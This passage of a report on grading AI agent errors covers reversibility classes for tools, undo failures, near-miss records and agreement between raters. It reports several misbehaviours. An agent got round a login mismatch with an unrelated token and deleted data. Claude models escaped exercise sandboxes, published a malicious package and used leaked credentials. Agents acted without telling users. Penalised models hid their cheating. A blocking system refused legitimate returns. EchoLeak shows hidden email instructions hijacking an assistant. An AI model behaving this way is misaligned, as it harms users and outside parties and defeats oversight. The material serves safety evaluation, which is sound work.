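Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. By these labels, more than half of the 203 tools that change something make changes that can't be undone. The draft labels describe what the tools can do and don't measure how often agents use them.

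MCP tools can carry four yes-or-no safety hints, described on the standard's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026): whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. A tool without hints counts as potentially destructive by default. None of the hints indicates whether a change can be undone. Software also should not trust hints from an unknown server, which could label a deletion tool as read-only.

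Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could compare them with their own draft labels. The two differed for 118 tools (24.5%), with the hints giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. Ten tools labelled irreversible had hints marking them as read-only. The hints can't mark a tool as compensable, so they disagreed with the draft labels on all 13 tools labelled compensable. Nobody has independently verified the draft labels, so the comparison can't show which source is right when they differ.

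The closest thing to a check on the draft labels is a review of 150 tools by Sufi, who rated 148 of them and agreed with the draft label for 75. Of the other 73 ratings, 67 were higher than the draft label. Sufi agreed with 58 of the 68 labels at the ends of the scale (R0 and R4), but with only 17 of the 80 in between. Only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 kept its label. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change, which are two of the conditions for R1.

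The review included every R1 and R2 tool, so the 51% match rate overstates disagreement across the registry. Weighted by how many tools have each label, the rate would be about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy or independent agreement, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved an AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings. At least one suggestion was wrong because the AI missed an option that let a browser search tool write a file. The review is still a good reason to distrust untested R1 labels.

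Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded benchmark runs to see where software using the classes would have stopped to ask for approval. They could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. The software would have stopped all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that only separates reading from writing would have stopped 18. All 11 extra stops depended on treating web retrieval as a possible way to leak data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The replay doesn't show what the agents or users would have done after a stop, and there are no data on whether the classes reduce harm in real use.

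### Restorations that erase later work

The recovery experiments are stronger evidence, because Waghmare and Sufi carried out the actions and then tried to undo them. In the file experiment, an agent edited a document, and in some trials someone else then edited it too. The researchers tested three ways of undoing the agent's edit on four versions of the file.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing else changed | Merge the versions |
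|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored, 4 of 4 | Restored, 4 of 4 | Restored, 4 of 4 |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erased their work, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 | Removed only the agent's edit, 4 of 4 |
| Someone edited the same line | Erased their work, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 |

Restoring the saved copy returned the file to exactly what it was before the agent touched it, but it also always erased any work a colleague had done on the file since then. A tester who compares only the restored file with the original would miss this loss.

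The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also erased the row.

The result was odder in Git, which records successive versions of files as "commits". The standard undo command steps back one commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. Even when there was no later work, the undo lost the markers of an unfinished merge between two versions, which is an exception to the R1 label for that tool.

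Recovery can also depend on the user's software. Reopening a closed tab brought back an unsaved draft from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers recovered an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor. Putting every "close tab" action in the same class would therefore be wrong for some users.

These were small tests on made-up files, and Waghmare and Sufi chose cases likely to expose problems. The tests show that particular undo methods can fail, which refutes any claim that those methods always work, but they don't measure how often undo fails in practice.

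### Searching for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take a different approach. Their system looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse what the agent is about to do, and blocks the action if it can't find a good enough one. A person first writes down how the available tools relate to each other, for example which tool exactly reverses another and which only compensates for it at some loss. The system then scores each step of the way back:

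step score = confidence in the rule × (1 − loss)

A step's score is the rule author's confidence that it can be undone, multiplied by one minus the loss from undoing it. The loss is zero for an exact reversal. A tool that uses up something irreplaceable or has an outside effect scores zero. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step and must reach 0.80 to pass. If the rule's author is 90% confident that a cancellation compensates for a booking at a 10% loss, the booking scores 0.81 and goes ahead. At a 20% loss, it scores 0.72 and the system blocks it.

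The score mixes the author's confidence in a reversal with the loss it would leave. An exact reversal that the author is 85% sure about scores 0.85, and so does a compensation that is certain to work but loses 15%. A rater would want to investigate the first and decide whether to accept the loss in the second, so it is better to record confidence and loss separately.

Kang and colleagues tested the system on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service, with six models. Task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The improvement was clearest for weaker models on airline tasks, but it may have come simply from blocking more actions. The airline tools include no exact reversals, since even rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number. A version that accepted only exact reversals therefore blocked nearly every change. That version improved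 one model's airline score by 0.087, while the full system improved it by 0.080.

Of the 1,745 actions the system blocked, 52% had no acceptable way to be undone and nearly 48% had an outside effect. In retail, the most frequently blocked actions included returns and exchanges, which customers often legitimately want. Kang and colleagues did not label which blocked actions were harmful, and the system never carried out the reversals it found. A high score is therefore a hypothesis, based on hand-written rules, about whether an action can be undone.

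### Classes based on an action's effects

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions to work out what an agent can do when a user changes their mind halfway through a task. An "idempotent" action, such as reading a file, changes nothing. A "reversible" action has an exact inverse, a "compensable" action has only an acceptable remedy, and an "irreversible" action has no practical remedy. The term "idempotent" can mislead, because programmers usually call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Deleting a file is idempotent in that sense, even though it changes something.

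Zhai and colleagues argue that an agent's flexibility is limited by what it has already done, since planning can't unsend an email. This follows almost directly from their definitions. They tested a method that goes back only to the earliest action that conflicts with the new request. With one model, it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the results were about equally good. The tools were simulated and their classes were already assigned, so the experiments don't show whether a rater could assign the classes correctly.

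Their example of a reversible action is creating a file, which can be undone by deleting it. This is true when the file has just been created, but once a colleague has added something to it, deleting the file has the same problem as deleting the database table above.

### Where the schemes disagree

| | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to an outsider | Irreversible, even if the sender can delete it | Scores zero | Compensable by a correction |
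| Notification set off by another change | Ignored; the change itself determines the class | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Time limit on undo | Optional entry in the tool's record | Possible as a condition that must hold before the action | No separate rule |
| Who does the undoing | Whoever is responsible, with existing authority | The agent, using listed tools | The agent |

The disagreement about email comes from treating different kinds of message alike. A quick correction can fix false information, such as a wrong meeting time sent to a customer, but it can't make the customer forget true information, such as a list of staff salaries. R4 is the safer default for messages to outsiders, and a rater can note when a correction would remove the practical harm.

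Actions that trigger notifications are harder to judge. Suppose an agent moves a meeting and the calendar automatically emails everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi's convention is to consider only whether someone can move the meeting back, but they acknowledge that the boundary between a notification and a disclosure needs clearer guidance. A workable rule is to count a notification as irreversible if the recipient might act on it before a correction arrives, as would usually be true of a notice that an account has closed.

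An action's rating can change when the time limit for undoing it passes. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour hold on deleted volumes. As far as the data are concerned, the hold moved the command that deleted PocketOS's data from R3 or R4 to R1, but only for those two days. A deletion at 6 p.m. on a Friday becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

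An undo window is also useless if nobody knows about the mistake. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned incomplete information. The agents acted more often when they could undo the action. In one version of the test, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. This weakens the case for letting agents perform R1 actions freely, because the suggested policy is to act and *then notify*. A tester should check that the notification happens.

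An action's rating can depend on who has to undo it, even when the technical facts stay the same. The PocketOS deletion was R3 for the customer, who could only ask for help, whatever it was for the host. Kang and colleagues are stricter, since their system considers only recovery through the agent's own tools and scores a hand-off to a human as zero. That is reasonable when deciding whether an agent should act alone, but a grader of past errors should also give credit for recovery by people.

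### A procedure for raters

The steps below use Waghmare and Sufi's classes, with added checks for deadlines and later work.

1. List everything the action changed, including any messages, payments or deletions it set off. If a safeguard blocked the action, list what it would have changed. In a test environment, assume the backups and permissions of the live system.
2. Write down who is responsible for undoing the action and the time of the rating.
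3. If the list is empty, choose R0.
4. Give R4 to any change that disclosed information to an outsider, or destroyed data of which no copy survives.
5. Give R1 to a change only if a full copy exists, the responsible person or agent can restore it without help before any deadline, the restoration keeps later work, and no outsider has acted on the change.
6. Give R2 to a change if a known remedy would satisfy the people affected at a limited cost.
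7. Give R3 to any other change that someone could still recover from, and R4 if nobody could.
8. Give the action the highest class on the list, record the deadline for undoing it, and grade severity separately.

Suppose an agent deletes a table of customer notes, and staff have added 200 notes since the latest backup a day ago. The older notes are R1 if the agent's user can restore them without help, and R3 if a database administrator has to do it. Unless the 200 newer notes exist somewhere else, such as in emails, they are R4, and so is the deletion as a whole. The deletion's severity depends on what those 200 notes were worth, which may be very little. The administrator should restore only the missing table, because restoring the whole database would erase a day's work in every other table.

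A sent email is R4 once it reaches an outsider. Some mail services hold messages for a few seconds so the sender can cancel them, and the email is R1 during that time. A harmless meeting reminder and a leaked salary list get the same class but different severity grades.

If an agent refunds $200 to the wrong customer, the company can pay the right customer and write off the loss. That remedy has a known cost, so the refund is R2. If the company insists on getting the money back, it needs the wrong customer to cooperate, and the refund becomes R3. Because the rating depends on the remedy, the rater should record which one the company intends to use. Zhai and colleagues would probably call the refund irreversible, since a settled payment is one of their examples.

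The schemes differ most on revoked access. Suppose an agent removes a colleague from a shared folder. Waghmare and Sufi put every change to access in R3. Zhai and colleagues would probably call the removal reversible, because someone can grant access again, and Kang and colleagues' system would allow it if its rules listed a tool for restoring access. By the steps above, the removal is R1 if the agent's user can restore the same permissions and does so before the colleague needs the folder, and R3 if only an administrator can restore them. If the colleague has already missed a deadline, that is a separate change with its own class, which may be R4. Granting access by mistake is usually worse, because removing it later doesn't recover anything the person has copied.

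A rater should also consider the order of actions within a run. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later. If an agent deletes a table's backup and then the table, the first deletion may look harmless on its own, but it changes the second from R1 to R4.

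## Recording near misses

When a permission check refuses an agent's delete command, there is no damage to grade, but the command might have worked with a different access token. Testers who record such near misses will find it hard to compare their records with other people's, because medicine, aviation and AI incident reporting each define the term differently.

### One blocked deletion, several definitions

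Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer's records, which nobody asked it to do, and a permission check refuses the command.

In medicine, the World Health Organization calls an incident a near miss if it did not reach the patient. The US Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) defined the term more widely, as an error that could have harmed the patient but didn't, because of chance, prevention or mitigation. This definition includes a wrong dose that a patient swallowed without ill effect.

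The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) uses a broad category, covering any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation", in the wording of Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*.

The OECD reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to harm and uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). The AI Incident Database instead has a single category for any alleged "harm or near harm event", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

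Psychologists who study near misses often include luck in the definition. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), for example, define a near miss in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* as an event in which chance helped to avert failure.

| Definition | How it classes the blocked deletion |
|---|---|
| World Health Organization | Near miss |
| Institute of Medicine | Near miss, averted by prevention |
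| NCC MERP index | Category B, an error that did not reach the patient |
| ICAO | Incident, if the attempt could have affected safety |
| OECD | Hazard, not an incident |
| AI Incident Database | Unclear, because "near" has no threshold |
| Dillon and Tinsley | Not a near miss, if the check worked as intended |

Now suppose there is no check, so the agent deletes the records, but an employee happens to find a forgotten copy and restores them before the customer notices. This is no longer a near miss under the World Health Organization's definition, because the error reached the customer, but it is now one under Dillon and Tinsley's, because luck prevented the loss.

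The choice also affects what a database contains, and sometimes whether the law requires a report. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the OECD's monitor includes hazards as well as incidents. But the monitor and the AI Incident Database both draw on news articles, and journalists rarely hear about a command that a permission check refused, so public databases are a poor guide to how often agents come close to causing harm.

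### What to write down

A tester can avoid most of this dispute by recording the facts that the definitions treat differently. The example below comes from the customer-account tasks used throughout this report.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Error | Sent an unrequested command to delete a customer's account |
| Credible worst outcome | Severe, one account; no copy of the records exists |
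| What stopped it | The system refuses to delete an account that has an unpaid invoice |
| Type of barrier | Luck |
| Barriers remaining | None |
| What the agent did next | Reported the refusal and continued the task |
| How the tester found it | Automatic search for refused commands |

A barrier can be designed, human or luck. It should count as designed only if someone put it there to stop this kind of error. The entry lists the invoice rule as luck, even though a programmer wrote it, because the rule exists to protect billing and would have let the agent delete any account that had paid its bills. By the same test, the offsite copies that saved PocketOS were luck, since Railway kept them in case a data centre failed.

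When a person stops an error, the record should likewise show whether that person's check was required or happened by chance. An employee who must approve every deletion will be there next time, but a colleague who happens to glance at the screen may not.

The agent's next action matters because some agents try to get around a refusal. The PocketOS agent ran into a login mismatch and then found another token. An agent that stops and asks after the same mismatch is safer, although both would have the same entry under "error".

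These fields can change how readers interpret a record with no severe failures. Suppose three of agent A's 450 minor failures were attempts to delete an account, and the invoice rule blocked all three. If half of all accounts have an unpaid invoice and A chose among them at random, the chance of all three being blocked was one in eight. On average, three such attempts would destroy 1.5 accounts, which would raise A's cost per task from $1.23 to about $16. A would still cost less than B's $40.80, but its lack of severe failures would no longer be much evidence of caution.

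### Why the last barrier tells more

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 wrongful deletions, and every attempt has to pass three independent barriers, each of which misses one error in ten. The first barrier stops 900 attempts, the second stops 90 and the third stops 9, so one deletion gets through.

For every loss, the first barrier catches 900 errors and the last catches nine, so a catch at the last barrier corresponds to a hundred times as much expected loss as a catch at the first. Catches at the last barrier are also easier to interpret, because a tester can predict losses from them using only that barrier's failure rate. Predicting losses from catches at the first barrier requires the failure rate of each of the three barriers.

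An error caught late is evidence that the earlier barriers don't work as well as people thought. If engineers believed the first two barriers each missed only one error in a thousand, they would expect both to miss an error once in a million attempts. Even one catch at the third barrier in 1,000 attempts would be good reason to doubt those figures.

In practice, barriers are often not independent, which makes late catches even more worrying. In the PocketOS case, one command removed both the live data and the ordinary backups. Similarly, if a company used copies of the same language model as agent and reviewer, both might misread the same instruction.

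Early catches are still useful for comparing agents, because the 900 refusals show how often the agent tries to delete things it shouldn't, and that is enough to measure the rate well. The nine late catches are a better indication of how much danger the company is in.

### Do near misses predict disasters?

Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), tell managers that they "can predict and prevent crises" by paying attention to near misses. Tinsley later wrote that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that near misses are good predictors. A forecaster needs to know how often near misses lead to disaster, and they may hardly ever do so, even if every disaster follows one.

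Near misses can far outnumber accidents. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance at four American airports, during which aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times but no taxiway collisions occurred. Atlanta had the most close calls, with 21 in 253,360 interactions between aircraft. Memphis had five in 16,433 interactions, so its rate was more than three times as high. Neither the counts nor the rates show whether the pilots were taking too many risks or were just good at operating close together.

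The classic argument that small accidents predict large ones comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers often drew this as a triangle and concluded that reducing the accidents at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion.

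The ratio has weak support. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check it, because the original records are missing. Heinrich also counted as "major" any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, which includes injuries far less serious than a disaster. Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports in 1969 and found ten minor injuries for each serious one, not 29.

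The more important objection is that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. Better handrails prevent sprained ankles but not chemical explosions. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

National figures show a similar pattern. From 2009 to 2019, recorded injuries and illnesses in American private industry fell from 3.6 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rate of fatal injuries among all workers was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. If the triangle's proportions were fixed, the death rate would also have fallen by about a fifth. But some of the drop in minor injuries may only reflect less reporting.

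Some evidence also supports Heinrich. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with more of the less severe injuries were also more likely to have fatal ones. We would expect this if badly run mines are worse at everything. Minor injuries are therefore useful for deciding which mines to inspect, but preventing them wouldn't necessarily prevent the deaths.

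The running example has the same problem. If we apply Heinrich's 29 to 1 ratio to the agents' minor failures, we would expect about 16 severe failures from agent A and five or six from agent B. Agent A had none and agent B had four. These numbers are invented, so they are not evidence against Heinrich, but an agent could easily produce them, because misspelling names and deleting accounts are different mistakes and an agent can make one often and the other rarely.

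Near misses are probably most useful when they share a mechanism with a disaster. For example, a blocked account deletion is good evidence about future account deletions, but a hundred misspelt names are not. A tester should group near misses by the kind of error and the worst credible outcome, and never use the total number to forecast disasters.

Grouping near misses can lead people to watch only the groups they already fear. The airline study that Georgetown University describes, which used data from 1990 to 2007, found that airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories with a history of causing accidents. They may have missed the lessons of other near misses, so a log of agent errors needs an "other" group that someone reads.

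### When a near miss looks like a success

Dillon and Tinsley tested how people judge a decision that turned out well only through luck. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of a space mission that ended in success, a near miss or failure, depending on which version they read. In Tinsley and colleagues' account of the study, the manager had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft happened to be at a favourable angle to the sun and could still send data.

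Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. They gave significantly different ratings after a failure, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three versions.

Another experiment tested whether near misses lead people to take more risks. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely and would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels if they drove on, a combined risk of 38%. Half the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

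Taking comfort from past survival may be rational. If each storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, a rover would survive three storms only about 22% of the time, so surviving three is some evidence that the 40% is too high. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people were updating on this kind of evidence. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability, which suggests that updating was not the main cause.

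Expertise doesn't seem to offer much protection. In later experiments, reported by Newswise in 2011, members of the public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters both bought less flood insurance if they had escaped a flood by chance. The choices were hypothetical and didn't involve supervising an AI agent, but a developer who reads "deletion blocked, no harm" every morning is in much the same position as the rover's drivers.

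The wording of a near-miss record may affect whether readers take precautions. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. People were more likely to take precautions when the information they received emphasised the harm that nearly occurred. "The system blocked a deletion" is therefore a worse summary than "The agent tried to delete the only copy of a customer's records, and would have succeeded if the customer had paid an invoice."

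### What to log for agents

A near miss leaves no damage, so the log may be the only evidence of it. Ezell and colleagues propose three kinds of information for investigating agent incidents, and their framework also covers hazards.

- **Activity logs** contain the prompts, outside information such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, and its responses and actions. They also cover the software around the model, with timestamps and identifiers.
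- **System documentation and access** covers the exact model and system version, settings such as random seeds, and a log of changes. Investigators may need access to the same version to re-create what happened.
- **Tool information** covers what each tool can do, how the agent gained access to it, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use.

To record near misses, developers most need a description of every action the agent attempted, including the ones that failed. A log of completed changes would omit the blocked deletion. A record of how the agent gained access is nearly as important. In the PocketOS case, this record would have shown that the token came from an unrelated file, even if the command that used it had failed.

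Prompts and browser history can contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in a report from what a developer should keep for investigators. A report might include only a redacted log, while the developer stores the full version for a limited time. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. A near miss causes no harm for anyone to complain about, so unless software flags the attempt within those 30 days, the evidence may be deleted before anyone looks for it.

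Their case study shows what investigators cannot learn without logs. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway, two faults that probably need different repairs.

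The model's written reasoning might help distinguish them, but like the PocketOS "confession", it is weaker evidence than the commands, so a grader should use it only as a clue to the cause.

### Grading harm in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated test environment where mistakes can't affect anyone. If an agent deletes a made-up customer there, the error hardly counts as a near miss, because no real customer was at risk.

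A tester can instead enter "none possible" for actual harm and grade potential harm based on the live system's safeguards. The sandbox's isolation doesn't count as a safeguard because the company will remove it when it deploys the agent. If the live system requires an employee to approve each deletion and the sandbox doesn't, the record should give the worst outcome with and without that approval.

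The tester should ask whether the task authorised the action, even if the agent knew that the customers were made up. An attack on a fictional company, for instance, is not an error if a developer requested it for a security test. An unrequested deletion is wrong whatever the agent thinks about its surroundings, and its belief that nothing is real may be mistaken.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus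 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anyone who graded these runs from the task description would have entered "none possible" under actual harm. That entry should require evidence that the sandbox was isolated, such as a failed attempt to reach an outside address before the test began.

### When reported near misses increase

Reports of near misses can rise even when near misses fall. Suppose an agent has 100 near misses in a month and staff report 20% of them, which makes 20 reports. The company then fixes some faults and makes reporting easier. The next month the agent has 80 near misses and staff report 60% of them, which makes 48 reports.

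To tell whether near misses are increasing or staff are just reporting more of them, a company needs a count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. The number of refused commands in the log is a good one if the permission rules and the number of tasks stay about the same, or if the analyst adjusts for changes. If reports rise and refusals don't, reporting has probably improved. There is no automatic count of near misses that only a person could notice, such as a wrong refund that an employee spots before approving it. For those, a tester can have someone review a random sample of runs and check what share of the near misses in it staff had already reported.

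Penalties can discourage developers from reporting near misses. Suppose a contract charges an agent's developer $500 for every near miss it reports. The developer can save money by making the agent safer, but it is quicker to stop reporting, narrow the definition of a near miss or switch off the log. The charge is the same for a narrowly avoided loss of a whole database as for a blocked typo, but the database report may also lead to awkward questions, so it could be the first kind the developer stops making.

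Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that ICAO's rules require investigators to examine near misses under a no-blame principle. In the United States, pilots and controllers report confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator also gives them limited immunity for events that did not end in an accident.

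A company that buys an agent may not want to give its developer complete immunity, since the developer would then have less reason to fix anything. A better contract would attach the penalty to near misses that the developer failed to report and an auditor later found in the logs, so that the developer would be better off reporting them.

Penalties may have a similar effect on the agent itself. Ezell and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalising models for reasoning about how to cheat on a task could lead them to hide the behaviour. An agent trained to produce fewer near-miss reports may make just as many errors and report fewer of them.

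## Checking that raters agree

The number of severe failures in a report depends partly on who did the grading. To check how much, testers usually have two people grade the same runs separately and measure how often they agree. The simplest measure, the percentage of runs they grade the same, makes raters look reliable whenever most runs are harmless, as they are with a good agent. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 report no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Five of the 55 involved no rating, and Caban chose papers to cover a range of problems, so the share of such papers across the field may be lower.

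### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters separately grade agent B's 200 failures from the running example.

| | Rater 2: minor | Rater 2: moderate | Rater 2: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: minor | 150 | 10 | 0 | 160 |
| Rater 1: moderate | 10 | 24 | 2 | 36 |
| Rater 1: severe | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 160 | 36 | 4 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of runs that get the same grade from both raters, here 176 of 200, or 88%. Some of that is luck. Each rater calls 80% of the failures minor, so two people who handed out grades at random in these proportions would both say "minor" 64% of the time. Adding the chances that both say "moderate" or both say "severe" brings chance agreement to 67.3%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond that:

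kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For this table, kappa is (0.88 − 0.673) / (1 − 0.673), or 0.63. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Plain kappa treats a minor–severe disagreement the same as a minor–moderate one. Weighted kappa penalises disagreements more the further apart the grades are. In the common quadratic version, a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one:

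weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

The raters in the table never differ by more than one level, so weighted kappa is higher, at 1 − 0.120/0.423 = 0.72. Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both grade every item. Fleiss' kappa works for larger panels, and Krippendorff's alpha also works when some ratings are missing.

A weighted kappa of 0.72 is just above the minimum of 0.70 that Caban proposes for safety ratings. But each rater called four runs severe, and they agreed on only two of them. Agent B costs $20.84 per task if the company counts only those two runs as severe, and $60.76 if it counts all six that either rater called severe. Agent A is cheaper in both cases, at $1.23, but B's published cost could be off by a factor of nearly three. A tester should therefore also calculate kappa for "severe" against all other ratings combined. Here, that kappa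 is only 0.49.

### When most cases are harmless

Now suppose the same raters grade all 10,000 of B's runs and agree that the other 9,800 contain no failure. They still disagree about the same 24 runs, but raw agreement rises from 88% to 99.76%, and plain kappa rises from 0.63 to 0.94. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but easy cases can still inflate it. The kappa for "severe" against everything else rises only from 0.49 to 0.50.

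Raters can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), general practitioners (GPs) searched prisoners' medical records for avoidable harm. Across 3,447 compared cases, the GPs agreed 92.9% of the time about whether there was any, but kappa was only 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.17).

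Those two figures imply that chance would have produced about 92% agreement. If both GPs in a pair reported harm equally often, each side reported it in roughly 145 cases, and both reported it in only about 23. Nearly all of the 92.9% agreement came from cases where neither GP reported harm.

The GPs agreed less often with the study's own patient-safety experts, at 69.0% of 335 cases, but kappa was higher, at 0.37, because harm was more common in this set and chance agreement was only about 51%. The GPs often reported harm where the experts saw poor care but no harm, partly because they had been trained to include anything they suspected. People who rate AI agents can make the same mistake if they treat every error as harm.

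Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether 100 edited test items had changed in the intended way. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98, which gives 98% agreement and a kappa of exactly 0. Because the first rater never said no, the sample can't show whether the two would recognise the same bad edits. On another question both raters always said yes, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides by zero. A tester who gets such a result should add severe cases to the sample before blaming the raters.

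### What people disagree about

For *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (2020), Lee, Yoon and colleagues asked 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals to grade nine written incidents. The questionnaire drew on the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) Harm Scale, with seven levels adapted from the NCC MERP index. Fleiss' kappa was 0.21 for the level of harm and 0.28 for its duration. The table shows how many nurses chose each level for three of the incidents, with the two near-miss levels combined. A "sentinel event" is an error that may have contributed to a death.

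| Incident | Near miss | No harm | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Sentinel event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery on the wrong site | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 72 | 203 |
| Mislabelled specimen | 3 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 66 | 103 |
| Medicine at the wrong time | 64 | 91 | 107 | 18 | 6 | 1 |

Two nurses picked at random would give the wrong-site surgery the same grade 57% of the time, but the mislabelled specimen only 33% of the time. A mislabelled specimen causes harm later, when someone treats the wrong patient or misses a disease, so some nurses were probably grading the most likely result and others the worst one.

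The scale may have caused some of the disagreement about the late medicine. Its "mild harm" level covers errors that needed monitoring to confirm they did *no* harm, so a nurse who went by the label could choose a different level from one who went by the definition.

Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training. Nearly all the nurses had received some patient-safety training, and 180 said it had covered how to grade incidents, but the researchers did not explain this scale to them first. The survey had no comparison group trained on the scale, so it can't show how much that training would have helped.

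American safety managers agreed much more closely when using the AHRQ scale, though still only moderately. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports kappas of 0.51 and 0.47 for two versions of it. On the newer version, more experienced raters reached 0.58. Managers mostly had trouble separating moderate harm from the levels just above and below it.

Merging severity levels can improve agreement. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) tested the NCC MERP index on users of MEDMARX, an American system for reporting medication errors. The 101 participants sorted 27 scenarios into the index's nine categories with a kappa of 0.61. Merging the nine categories into six raised kappa to 0.74.

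Merging severity levels can raise agreement but remove the distinction that matters most. In the table for agent B, combining "moderate" and "severe" raises plain kappa from 0.63 to 0.69, but readers of the report can no longer tell a wrong refund from a destroyed account.

### Training and decision rules

The MEDMARX study also tested whether a step-by-step procedure helps, by randomly assigning participants to use the index alone, a paper algorithm or a computer algorithm. Agreement did not differ between the groups, which is a reason not to expect too much from a decision tree. The result is weaker evidence about new raters using a new scale, because the participants already worked with a system for reporting medication errors and even the index alone has written definitions.

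Examples of borderline cases may do more to help raters agree. In *How2Everything* (2026), annotators looked for critical failures in step-by-step instructions written by language models. In early pilots, many either marked every difference from a reference answer as critical or missed serious failures because the text read smoothly. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.273. The researchers then revised the training and added examples showing which differences mattered. Agent testers could do the same with pairs of similar runs, such as a deletion with a usable backup and a deletion without one.

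Another approach is to make raters pass a test. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists graded the same patient records and discussed their differences. They reached a kappa of at least 0.76 on severity before working alone, and a check a year later gave 1.0. The study had no untrained group, so the improvement may have come from a year of practice, but the check confirmed that the raters still agreed.

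### Severity depends on who is asked

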